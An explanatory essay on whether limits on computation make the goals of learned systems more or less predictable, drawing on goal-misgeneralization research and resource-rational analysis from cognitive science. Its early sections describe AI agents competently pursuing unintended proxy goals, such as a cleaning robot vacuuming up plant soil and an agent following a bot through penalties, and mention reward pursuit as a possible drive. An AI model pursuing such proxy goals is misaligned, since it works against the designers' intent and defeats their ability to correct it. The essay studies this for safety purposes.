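# Do limits on computation make the goals of learned systems more or less predictable?

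## What is being asked: goals, budgets and kinds of predictability

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. Their makers decide what to train them on and how to score them, but do not directly decide what goal the finished system will pursue, and sometimes find out only when conditions change. Every learned system also has limited memory, training and time to produce an answer. There are good reasons to expect these limits to make a system's eventual goal easier to predict, and good reasons to expect the opposite. The question matters for AI safety because a designer who can foresee a wrong goal can train against it. Many of the ideas come from cognitive science, where resource-rational analysis explains human behaviour as the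 best use of limited computation.

### How a system learns

Most current learned systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula that turns an input, such as a camera image or a sentence, into an output. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. When the outputs are actions, engineers call the rule that maps observations to actions a policy.

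Training sets the parameters. In training by examples, the developer supplies inputs together with the right outputs. The training algorithm runs an input through the network, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, a scoring rule replaces the right answers. The system acts, the rule returns a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Both methods work from outputs and scores, so they keep whatever parameters score well, regardless of why.

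Training also depends on chance. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and in training it fixes the initial parameter values and the order of the training data. Runs of the same recipe with different seeds usually give similar results, but not always. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares nine versions of one language model that differ only in seed. Two of them had sudden spikes in error during training and ended up much further from the rest.

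### The intended goal and the goal that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household cleaning robot. The designer rewards the robot for clean floors, which are the *intended objective*, meaning what the designer wants the system to pursue. In the training rooms the easiest dust to collect lies on the floor, so a robot that works to fill its dust bag scores as well as one that works to clean. A full bag is a *proxy goal*, one that matches the intended objective in training but may not match it later. In a home with a potted plant, the bag-filling robot vacuums up the soil as competently as it collected dust in training. A trained system's *behavioural objective* is the goal that best explains what it does in both old and new conditions, which for this robot is a full bag.

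The robot's failure is a case of *goal misgeneralization*, which is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in conditions unlike those of training. Competence is part of the definition, so a robot that jammed against the pot because it had never encountered a plant would have shown only a failure of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one simulated agent. The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that did so. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent misgeneralized its goal. It skilfully followed the new bot and kept incurring penalties, even though its observations included them.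 The reward had been correct throughout, so the failure was not caused by a badly specified reward.

Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ on whether the system must be capable of the intended task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system act capably, earn little reward in the new conditions and appear to optimize some other reward. In its best-known example, an agent learned to run to the end of a game level instead of to the coin there. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. Under Shah's definition, a network too small to pursue the intended goal would count as a capability failure, however skilfully it pursued something else. The first, broader definition is safer for a question about limits, because a tight limit may be what puts the intended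 goal out of reach.

### What the word "goal" commits one to

Nothing so far requires the robot to store a goal anywhere. To attribute a goal is to claim that the goal explains the behaviour better than rival accounts do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing things the intentional stance, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats it as a perspective that an observer may take or leave, not as a property of the system. Langosco and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. They compare two accounts of an observed course of behaviour, τ. On the "agent" account, the system is optimizing some reward R. On the "device" account, it follows a fixed rule with no aim. If the agent account gives the behaviour the higher probability on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule ranks the candidate goals:

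$$P(R \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

A goal's credibility after the observation is proportional to how well it predicts the behaviour, multiplied by how plausible it was beforehand.

It can be too easy to attribute goals in this way. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and a similarly trivial objective fits any fixed behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that walks towards cheese may be after that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and they conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. How precisely a goal is specified is partly the observer's choice, but there is an observable difference between what a robot that seeks clean floors does to the plant and what a robot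 that seeks a full bag does to it.

A stronger claim is that a policy has internally represented goals. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say a policy has such goals when it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcomes. This claim is about how the policy selects its behaviour, so evidence about behaviour alone does not settle it.

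### What can run short

*Resource pressure* is any cost or cap on what a system may use. Five resources matter most, and different people and things ration them.

| Resource | What a shortage restricts | Who or what imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | How complicated a policy the network can hold | The designer who picks its size; the memory of the hardware |
| Training steps | How far the search for good parameters gets | The developer's money and deadlines; the supply of data |
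| Information per decision | How much of the situation can influence an action | Sensors; the length of input the designer allows; in people, attention |
| Planning depth | How many steps ahead the system works out consequences | The designer who sets the horizon; the clock |
| Running time | How much computation goes into one answer | The operator who pays, the user who waits, or a penalty during training |

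Some limits are hard caps and others are prices. Network size is a cap: beyond a certain complexity the network cannot represent a function at all. A developer can also charge for complexity, by subtracting a penalty from the training score. If V is the value of a policy π and C its cost, a cap B and a price λ pose two different problems:

$$\max_\pi V(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ C(\pi)\le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \big[\,V(\pi)-\lambda\, C(\pi)\,\big]$$

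Suppose the cleaning robot can plan its route up to four rooms ahead, and the successive rooms of planning save 10, 6, 3 and 1 minutes of work. Under a cap of two rooms, it plans two ahead. Under a penalty of 2 minutes per room planned, it plans three ahead, because planning the fourth would save only 1 minute. In a small flat where every saving is a quarter as large, the capped robot still plans two rooms ahead, but the penalized robot plans only one. An observer can therefore predict the capped robot from the cap, but needs to know both the penalty and how much time planning saves to predict the other. Some penalties arise without anyone choosing them. For example, neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even when the developer has set no penalty on complexity.

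### Five kinds of predictability

A heating controller has two buttons, "warmer" and "cooler". Its makers train it and watch it through a cold January, and it presses "warmer" every time.

*Action predictability* is how well an observer can say what a system will do in a given situation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) measures the predictability of outcomes such as success and safety, and the same measure works for actions. The measure is the lowest expected error reached by any of a fixed set of forecasting methods that the observer has the resources to run. Predictability therefore depends on the observer's budget as well as on the system. Chance can also keep the error above zero. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, even the best possible forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21. For the January controller, the lowest error is zero, because the constant guess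 "warmer" is always right.

*Goal identifiability* is how far observed behaviour fits one goal and rules out others. The controller's behaviour barely identifies its goal. It may be holding the room at 20 degrees, but its January record fits equally well with making the room as hot as possible, burning as much gas as possible, or pressing the left-hand button. Each of these four goals gives the record a probability of one, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative plausibilities unchanged. The observer has predicted the controller perfectly for a month without learning which goal it has. Hubinger and colleagues similarly describe an agent that maximizes presses of a button and another that maximizes light from the lamp the button controls. The two behave identically as long as nothing else lights the lamp. A hot day in July would help narrow down the controller's goal. If it kept pressing "warmer",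 the observer could rule out the 20-degree goal, but not the possibility that the device has no aim at all.

*Goal predictability* is how well an observer can predict the behavioural objective from the training set-up, before any test in new conditions. Identifiability, by contrast, concerns the record of what a system did. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* bases such predictions on two factors: which motives lead to behaviour that training reinforces, and which motives the learning process favours for other reasons. The second is poorly understood. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, calls the prediction of which concepts a network will most easily learn as goals "more an art than a science". When Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters estimated what would drive one imagined future system, they gave probabilities of 50, 5 and 20 per cent that the pursuit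 of reward itself would feature prominently.

Forecasts of that kind also depend on *run-to-run consistency*, whether training again with a different random seed gives the same behavioural objective. If it does not, the best possible forecast from the recipe is a probability for each possible objective. The evidence is mixed. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained misgeneralized in the same way across several seeds. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the initial parameters and the order of the data made no difference to accuracy on familiar inputs, but either one could shift accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, in the extreme case by more than 90 percentage points. These differences in accuracy do not establish that the runs learned different goals, but they do show that runs with identical training scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

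*Try-to-try consistency* is whether one trained system does the same thing when it gets the same task again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure part of it by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)². A system that succeeds half the time scores zero, and a system that always fails scores one, because it fails consistently. Across 15 models, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability, which includes consistency. Inconsistency also makes it harder to infer a system's goals, because a mistake that varies from one try to the next is weak evidence of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides models' errors over repeated samples into a systematic part and a scattered part, and finds that scatter made up more of the error on questions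 where the models reasoned for longer.

### Two opposed expectations

One view is that tight limits make goals easier to predict. A policy that fits into n bits is one of at most 2ⁿ policies, so each bit the designer removes halves that maximum. An observer who knows the limits can rule out every goal that would take too much memory or computation to represent or pursue. The kind of limit also helps with prediction. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, pressure for a short description favours a single general motive that works in every context, while pressure for speed may favour a collection of heuristics, which are quick rules that work well in the usual cases without computing the best answer. On this view, a system with ample resources is harder to predict because it could represent and pursue almost any goal.

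Limits on computation could also make goals less predictable, because they may well rule out the intended goal. A system that cannot represent its designer's objective can at best approximate it, and even a system that could represent it may do better with a substitute. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes, and who must work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Using pain as a guide takes far less computation. Langosco and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, make the same point about artificial agents: those with little experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. Limited computation therefore favors proxies, complex environments offer many of them, and the designer has no obvious way to tell which one training will settle on.

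Both expectations can be right about the same system, because the few goals that fit within a limit on computation may not include the right one. Whether the limit helps a forecaster depends on whether the candidate goals need different amounts of computation, and whether anyone can work out those amounts beforehand. Suppose the cleaning robot can read the fullness of its bag from a single sensor but needs a camera and a good deal of computation to judge a floor. A tight budget then makes the bag the likely goal, and the robot's maker could have foreseen the potted plant. If the whirr of the motor and the weight of the robot are just as easy to track and rise just as reliably with cleaning, the same budget rules out the floor, but the maker has to guess among the other three.

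## Resource-rational analysis: explaining behaviour by limits

To foresee the accident with the potted plant, the robot's maker would have to predict what a system will do from the limits on its computation. Psychologists and economists have tried to do this for people since the 1950s. They started from expected utility theory, in which a person weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people depart from this standard in systematic ways, and they attributed the errors to heuristics. That explained many past mistakes but was little help in predicting new ones. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) notes that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often difficult to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Resource-rational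 analysis is an attempt to derive the heuristic from the limits on what the person can compute.

### From bounded rationality to bounded optimality

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 and 1956 that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it, an idea known as *bounded rationality*. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths illustrate it with a person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, the person can take it without looking at the remaining five. The rule saves effort, but an observer who wants to predict the choice still has to find out what the person counts as good enough.

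In the psychologist John Anderson's *rational analysis* (1990), the analyst states the goal of a mental process, models the environment in which it works, and derives the best behaviour, assuming as little as possible about mental limits. The predictions are precise but leave out errors caused by a shortage of time or memory.

Researchers in artificial intelligence found a way to include limits on computation. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) define *bounded optimality* as a property of programs instead of actions. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Even a very slow machine has a best program, although it may be unable to compute the best possible action.

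### The definition and the procedure

Lieder and Griffiths carry this test over to the human mind. For a single decision or judgment, the resource-rational strategy is

$$h^{*}(s_0,B,E)=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\mid h,s_0,B,E\big]\Big)$$

Here B is the brain and H_B is the set of strategies it can carry out. The starting situation s₀ covers what the person observes and already believes, and E is the environment, which determines how often each outcome follows. The function u gives the value of the result, and 𝔼 is an average over everything that might happen. The cost depends on the time t_h the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ it ties up during that time, and the opportunity cost λ of those resources, which is what the person could have gained per unit of time by using them for something else.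 The best strategy, h*, is the one in H_B with the highest expected value after subtracting the expected cost.

The formula can be used to calculate a threshold for "good enough". Suppose a person has a pile of envelopes, each holding between 0 and 25 cents, with every amount equally likely. Opening an envelope takes a cent's worth of effort, and the person may keep the best one opened. If the best envelope so far holds x cents, opening another raises the winnings by (25 − x)²/50 cents on average. That gain falls below 1 cent once x passes about 18, so the best strategy is to stop at the first envelope with 18 cents or more. If opening an envelope takes 4 cents' worth of effort, the threshold drops to about 11.

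*Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* (Lieder, 2018) describes a computer search for the best strategy in a betting task where the top payoff was 25 cents and reading a payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent. The search found a heuristic that psychologists had not described before. Someone using it checks only what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more. In a follow-up experiment, people used this heuristic very often in the conditions that favoured it. But across several such tasks, Lieder estimates that human decisions were at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could have been.

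Lieder and Griffiths treat the equation as one that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved already, so a person only has to follow a simple rule rather than solve it in their head. Since nobody knows the environment exactly, they also give a version of the equation that averages over all the environments consistent with a person's experience. Even then, they do not expect perfect solutions, because evolution and learning also have limits.

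An analysis has five steps:

1. State the task and what would count as solving it.
2. State which operations the mind has available, what each one costs, and what extra accuracy is worth.
3. Derive the strategy that makes the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where they disagree, revise the task, the operations or the costs and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

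### Anchoring: stopping an estimate early

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. They then asked participants to estimate the number of countries. The estimates leaned towards the wheel's number, even though it had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them, the anchor, and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

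When time is limited, it may be best to stop adjusting a guess early. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman studied this trade-off between time and accuracy in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*. They used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a statistical method that makes small random changes to a guess and tends to keep those that make it more plausible. In simulations that Lieder describes, the anchor, or starting guess, no longer influenced the estimate after 250 adjustments, but the best number of adjustments was so low that the estimate still leaned towards the anchor.

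As a simplified case, suppose a person's first guesses about bus times are typically 16 minutes out, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. Successive adjustments then remove 8, 4, 2 and 1 minutes. If each minute of error loses 10 points and each adjustment takes time worth 15 points, the third adjustment is worthwhile because it saves 20 points, but the fourth saves only 10. The person therefore stops after three adjustments, with an estimate 2 minutes short, on the anchor's side. If time is worth twice as much, the estimate ends up 4 minutes short. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the error, and that the error will grow when time is more valuable and shrink when mistakes lose more points.

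Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018) by asking people to predict bus departures. Participants saw a timetable and ten past departure times, learned when a passenger had reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger's bus would leave. Each participant worked under four sets of incentives, which combined a penalty of 0 or 10 points per unit of error with a penalty of 0 or 30 points per second. In the first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, the researchers estimated each person's starting guess from the pattern of answers. In the second, with 43 people, they supplied an anchor by first asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. The table gives the average adjustment as a percentage of the distance from the anchor to the true departure time.

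| What cost points | Own starting guess | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor errors | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Errors only | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Time only | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Both | 42.5 | 32.0 |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when the penalty for errors was high and less when the penalty for time was high. The sizes of their adjustments matched the predictions less well. When only time was penalised, the best policy was to answer at once with no adjustment, yet people still adjusted a fifth to a quarter of the way. The larger adjustments are hard to judge because the delays were partly random, so even an ideal forecaster could not have predicted them fully. Lieder and colleagues point out that the experiments tested only two levels of each penalty, so they cannot show whether people vary their effort gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

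Later tests give the theory less support. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no effect of time pressure on anchoring in four studies with 898 participants and analysis plans fixed in advance. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was either double or half the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones, but a two-minute limit on the whole task did not significantly widen the gap. This was a weak test of time pressure, because both groups spent very roughly 7 to 10 seconds on each river. People without a limit answered nearly all 30 questions in a median of 266 seconds, while most of those with the limit answered only 12 to 17, in a median of 124 seconds.

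The fourth study is harder to dismiss. It used standard anchoring questions with a time limit on each one, and it found anchoring but no effect of time. A defender of the theory could answer that Röseler and colleagues did not reward accuracy. If errors carry no penalty, people have little reason to keep adjusting even without a deadline, so a deadline would change little. The definition does imply this, but a defender could use the same answer to excuse almost any failed prediction in an experiment without rewards.

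Other recent evidence is mixed. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found that people anchored more when their minds were busy with something else, as the theory predicts. Rewards for accuracy had little or no effect, although the theory predicts that they should reduce the bias. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) had found no effect of mental load in three replications with 657 participants. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked people's eye movements as they made estimates. They concluded that people stop adjusting early, and that there is also a second process in which the anchor brings matching information to mind. Anchoring itself is well established, but an explanation by limits needs it to vary with time and stakes, and the evidence for that is much weaker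 outside the bus task.

As well as anchoring, the method uses a limit to explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen, such as terrorist attacks and lottery wins. In Lieder's model, a person judges an action by imagining a few of its outcomes. The best way to use those few simulations is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its value lies from the average. If one outcome has a 1 per cent chance and a value 50 units from the average, and the other has a 99 per cent chance and a value 1 unit away, the rare outcome takes up about a third of the simulations. The person corrects for this afterwards, but with so few simulations some of the bias remains. People's estimates followed the predicted pattern, with larger overestimates for more extreme events.

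### Planning: what to think about next

Planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step ahead. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) summarizes a resource-rational model of how people deal with this. A single step of planning may be worthwhile only because of the further steps it makes possible, so the model treats planning as a series of decisions about what to consider next and when to stop.

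Psychologists at Princeton University and elsewhere tested the model in four experiments that made planning visible. In the first, 95 participants guided a cartoon spider along three links of a web, collecting −10, −5, 5 or 10 points at each stop. The screen hid the points until the participant clicked on a stop, and each click brought a three-second wait. Clicking therefore stood in for thinking ahead. The web had only eight routes but allowed more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks. For any given price per click, a computer can find the strategy that maximizes

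$$\mathbb{E}[\text{points on the chosen route}]-\lambda\times(\text{number of clicks})$$

In this web the best strategy mostly explores whichever route looks most promising so far, and stops when one route is well ahead of the next best. Participants clicked on a most promising route 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking and 74.6 to 100 per cent for the optimal strategy, depending on the price of a click. On average they earned 0.92 points per round less than the best possible score for their number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. The optimal model best explained the behaviour of 45 participants and a simple rule of exploring the most promising route best explained that of 41 others, but the two strategies are hard to tell apart in this web.

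The second experiment, with 298 participants, separated them by moving the large rewards. If only the first stop on each path could hold a large amount, the best strategy was to check all the first stops before going deeper, and if only the last stop could, the best strategy was to follow one path to its end before trying another. Participants changed their search order to match, and no single fixed heuristic reproduced the pattern in every version of the task. The model passed a harder test than fitting a curve to one set of data, because it predicted how behaviour would change with the environment.

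A third experiment removed the rule that people had to reveal stops in order from the start. When the largest rewards lay at the ends of the routes, people looked there first, as the model predicted. When rewards were equally varied everywhere, they still mostly worked forwards from the start. In 92.4 per cent of clicks, they revealed a stop only after the one before it, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal strategy. Adding a preference for forward search improved the model's predictions, and the researchers suggested that thinking about events out of order takes extra effort. The small web and the revealed numbers stayed on the screen throughout, so the results leave open how well people plan from memory.

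### Can the method explain anything?

Critics object to additions like that preference because, if the analyst can choose the mental operations and their costs after seeing the results, some choice will make almost any behaviour look optimal. Commentaries published with *Resource-rational analysis* raised versions of this objection, and Lieder and Griffiths replied to them. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out that existing models assume widely different limits and that there is no principled way to choose among them. Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell objected that the analyst can also adjust the assumed environment, by supposing that a strategy that performs badly today evolved for different surroundings. They wrote that, with this freedom, there is "almost nothing" the approach "cannot account for."

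The reply partly illustrates the complaint. Two other critics, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, had pointed to everyday failures of memory. Lieder and Griffiths answered that memory may be close to optimal for problems that mattered in evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, and therefore worse for tasks such as memorizing ten-digit numbers. That may well be true, but someone would have to test it separately before it could support the theory.

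Proponents of resource-rational analysis mainly defend it by arguing that it restricts what can be assumed, because an analyst must either base a proposed limit on evidence or test it. They agree that finding the right limits is a bottleneck for the approach. They treat optimality as a device for searching through possible explanations, not as a claim about the mind, so success shows that the device is useful but does not prove that people are resource-rational.

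This defence works better for some studies than others. In the bus experiments, the researchers set the penalties for time and error, and the results could have gone the other way. In the planning experiments, they estimated the penalty for a click from behaviour, but checked the model on rounds they had not used for the estimate. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) extends the approach to the history of mathematics, explaining advances such as logarithms as ways around the limits of human thought. In that account, the penalty may be for the number of operations, the effort of searching, the demand on memory or the depth of planning. With so many options, it is hard to think of a successful notation that would count against the theory. A test can refute a particular model if its author fixes the penalties beforehand, but it cannot refute the general framework.

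### The analyst supplies the goal

In both sets of experiments the researchers knew people's goal because they had paid them for points. The definition also takes the goal as given, since the analyst supplies the utility function u and derives the strategy h*. A resource-rational model can therefore have high action predictability without adding anything to goal predictability. Benthall and Lujan (2026) say in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that rational analysis interprets behaviour as directed towards goals even when the behaviour at first looks suboptimal. This interpretation is an assumption of the method rather than a finding.

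Inferring the goal from behaviour is difficult even when the model is right, because behaviour depends on how the value of a result is weighed against the time and computation used to reach it. In the simplified bus example, doubling the weight on time left the estimate 4 minutes short. Halving the penalty for an error has the same effect, so an observer who sees the 4-minute bias cannot tell whether the person is in a hurry or cares little about being wrong. The fifth step of the procedure adds to the difficulty by letting the analyst revise the goal as well as the weight on time and computation. Earlier rational analyses explained some apparent errors by proposing that people had goals other than the ones the experimenter intended.

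Szollosi and Newell's comparison of people with a cash register is also relevant to machines. A programmer decides what a cash register is for, so an analyst can take its purpose as known and ask how it achieves it. They argue that people keep inventing new problems for themselves, and that a theory of thought should explain where those purposes come from. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the method can treat problems people set themselves as if evolution had set them. The analysis can then proceed once someone knows what the problem is.

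A learned system is only partly like the cash register, because its developer chooses the score but not the goal. Oh and Gobet describe a training method for language models whose reward has the same form as the definition above. The reward rises when a model's written reasoning makes the correct answer more likely, and falls as that reasoning gets longer. Models trained this way write less on easy problems and more on hard ones, as one would expect from the formula. One cannot tell from the formula whether such a model pursues correct answers or a proxy goal. The same uncertainty remains when researchers apply rational analysis to neural networks, or when scarce information leads to policy compression, in which one action serves many situations. If the analyst enters clean floors as the cleaning robot's goal, the method can predict which corners a hurried robot will skip, but to predict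 the trouble with the potted plant, the analyst would have to enter a full bag as the goal.

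## When information is costly: default actions and compressed policies

The cleaning robot could do less sensing by making the same pass through every room, though it would waste some effort in clean rooms and miss some dirt in filthy ones. Psychologists call this *policy compression*. An agent with a compressed policy ignores some differences between situations and relies on actions that do well in many of them. Policy compression is a form of resource-rational analysis in which the scarce resource is information. For small problems, we can calculate the best policy exactly at every level of scarcity, so we can check whether a tighter limit makes an agent easier to predict.

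### Measuring how much an action depends on the situation

The calculation needs a measure of how much information a policy uses. *Mutual information*, a quantity from information theory, is the average amount that knowing the situation S reveals about the action A:

$$I(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Here P(s) is how often situation s arises, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that situation, and P(a) is how often it takes action a overall. If the agent uses the same mix of actions in every situation, every ratio is one and every logarithm is zero, so the mutual information is zero. If four equally common situations each have their own action, the mutual information is two bits, where a bit is the information gained from answering one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

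In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) call this quantity policy complexity and distinguish it from the number of operations an algorithm performs. A robot might need hours of computation to discover that it should always turn left, but the resulting policy has zero complexity.

Mutual information also equals the variety of the agent's actions overall minus the randomness that remains once the situation is known. An agent can therefore save information by using fewer different actions, which makes it easier to predict, or by choosing more randomly in each situation, which makes it harder to predict.

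### The best policy at a given price

Let Q(s,a) be the expected reward for action a in situation s, and let 1/β be the price of information. The agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,I(S;A)$$

Capping the information an agent can use is equivalent to penalizing it for each unit it uses, because some penalty leads to the same policy as the cap. Lai and Gershman show that this penalty is the slope of the curve relating reward to information, which is the rate at which reward would rise with a little more capacity.

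To find the best policy, suppose the agent shifts a little probability towards action a in situation s. The shift brings in Q(s,a) and adds an information cost of (1/β) log[π(a|s)/P(a)]. At the best policy, no shift from one action to another can help, so the difference between the two must be the same for every action the agent uses in that situation:

$$Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}=c(s)$$

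Solving for π, and choosing c(s) so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}P(a')\,e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

In every situation the agent starts from the same default, its overall mix of actions P(a), and shifts it towards the actions that work best there. When using information is heavily penalized, β is small and the shift is slight. The default depends on the policy, since P(a) is the average of π(a|s) over situations, so a computer finds both by updating each in turn.

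The default could explain *perseveration*, the tendency to repeat an action whether or not it suits the present situation. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in 1911 that repetition alone makes an action more likely. In the formula, an action that is common in other situations becomes more likely in the present one, even if it brings no reward here.

### Two states and two actions

Suppose state 1 occurs 80 per cent of the time and calls for action A, while state 2 occurs 20 per cent of the time and calls for action B. A match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. Writing q for the overall probability of A, the formula gives

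$$\pi(A\mid 1)=\frac{q\,e^{\beta}}{q\,e^{\beta}+1-q},\qquad \pi(B\mid 2)=\frac{(1-q)\,e^{\beta}}{q+(1-q)\,e^{\beta}}$$

Since q must equal the average of A's probability over the two states, a little algebra yields

$$q=\frac{0.8\,e^{\beta}-0.2}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

This reaches 1 when β is ln 4, or about 1.39. For any smaller β, the formula gives an invalid probability, and the best policy is to always choose A. The table shows what happens as β rises and the penalty on information falls. Its last column gives the expected squared error of an observer who knows the policy, sees the state and makes the best possible forecast of the action.

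| β | Price per bit | A in state 1 | B in state 2 | Average reward | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 4 or less | 0.50 or more | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| ln 5 | 0.43 | 99% | 21% | 0.83 | 0.041 |
| ln 9 | 0.32 | 98% | 56% | 0.90 | 0.062 |
| ln 99 | 0.15 | 99.8% | 96% | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The agent is perfectly predictable when the penalty for using information is very high or zero. In between, it behaves erratically in state 2. At β = ln 9, it chooses B there only about 56 per cent of the time, so even an observer who knows everything about the agent can predict that choice only slightly better than chance. This erratic policy is the best the agent can do. Each bit reduces the reward by 0.32, and the policy uses about a quarter of a bit per decision, for a net reward of 0.82. Always choosing A uses no information and yields 0.80, while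 perfect matching uses 0.72 bits and yields about 0.77.

Loosening the limit a little makes the agent's next action harder to predict and its goal easier to identify. While the agent always chooses A, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it wants to match the state or just likes A, as with the heating controller in January. We can rule out that it wants to mismatch the state, since it would then always choose B. At β = ln 9, the agent's actions are close to their least predictable, but five visits to state 2 have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one B, which an agent that only liked A would never choose.

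Under the tightest limits, the agent is perfectly predictable only if one action is a clear favourite. If the two states were equally common, the agent would match the state with probability e^β/(1 + e^β), and its choices would approach coin tosses as the limit on information tightened. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes policies under excessively tight limits as more random.

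A tightly limited agent may also fail to find its best default. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulates an agent choosing among three options with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, though the agent is unsure of each. As the penalty for using information rose, the agent went from varied choices to always taking the best option, and then to choosing all three equally often. Choosing equally often cannot be optimal, because always taking the best option also needs no information and has a higher expected reward. The likely cause is that the algorithm starts from equal probabilities and runs for a fixed number of rounds, each of which hardly changes those probabilities when the penalty is very large.

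### What people do

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. Participants saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward for it, usually with two seconds to respond. In one task, one image came up 60 per cent of the time instead of a third, so its key became the most common one. When people chose a wrong key for another image, they chose the common key more often than the other wrong key, although both earned equally little reward. The bias was small, at about 0.25 standard deviations for one of the rarer images and 0.15 for the other.

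In a second task, two of the three images had two correct keys each, and one key was correct for all three. People preferred this shared key to the equally good alternative by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also earned more reward, with less complex policies, than when every image had its own key. A standard reinforcement-learning model and one with limited working memory both predict no preference between equally rewarded keys.

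The third task halved the time limit to one second. The same key was correct for two of the images, and under time pressure people pressed it more often for the image where it was wrong. Policy complexity and reward both fell by about half a standard deviation. The time pressure made it easier to guess which mistake people would make, but their choices also became more random, which made any single choice harder to predict. They resembled the erratic agent in the middle of the table more than the one that always chooses A.

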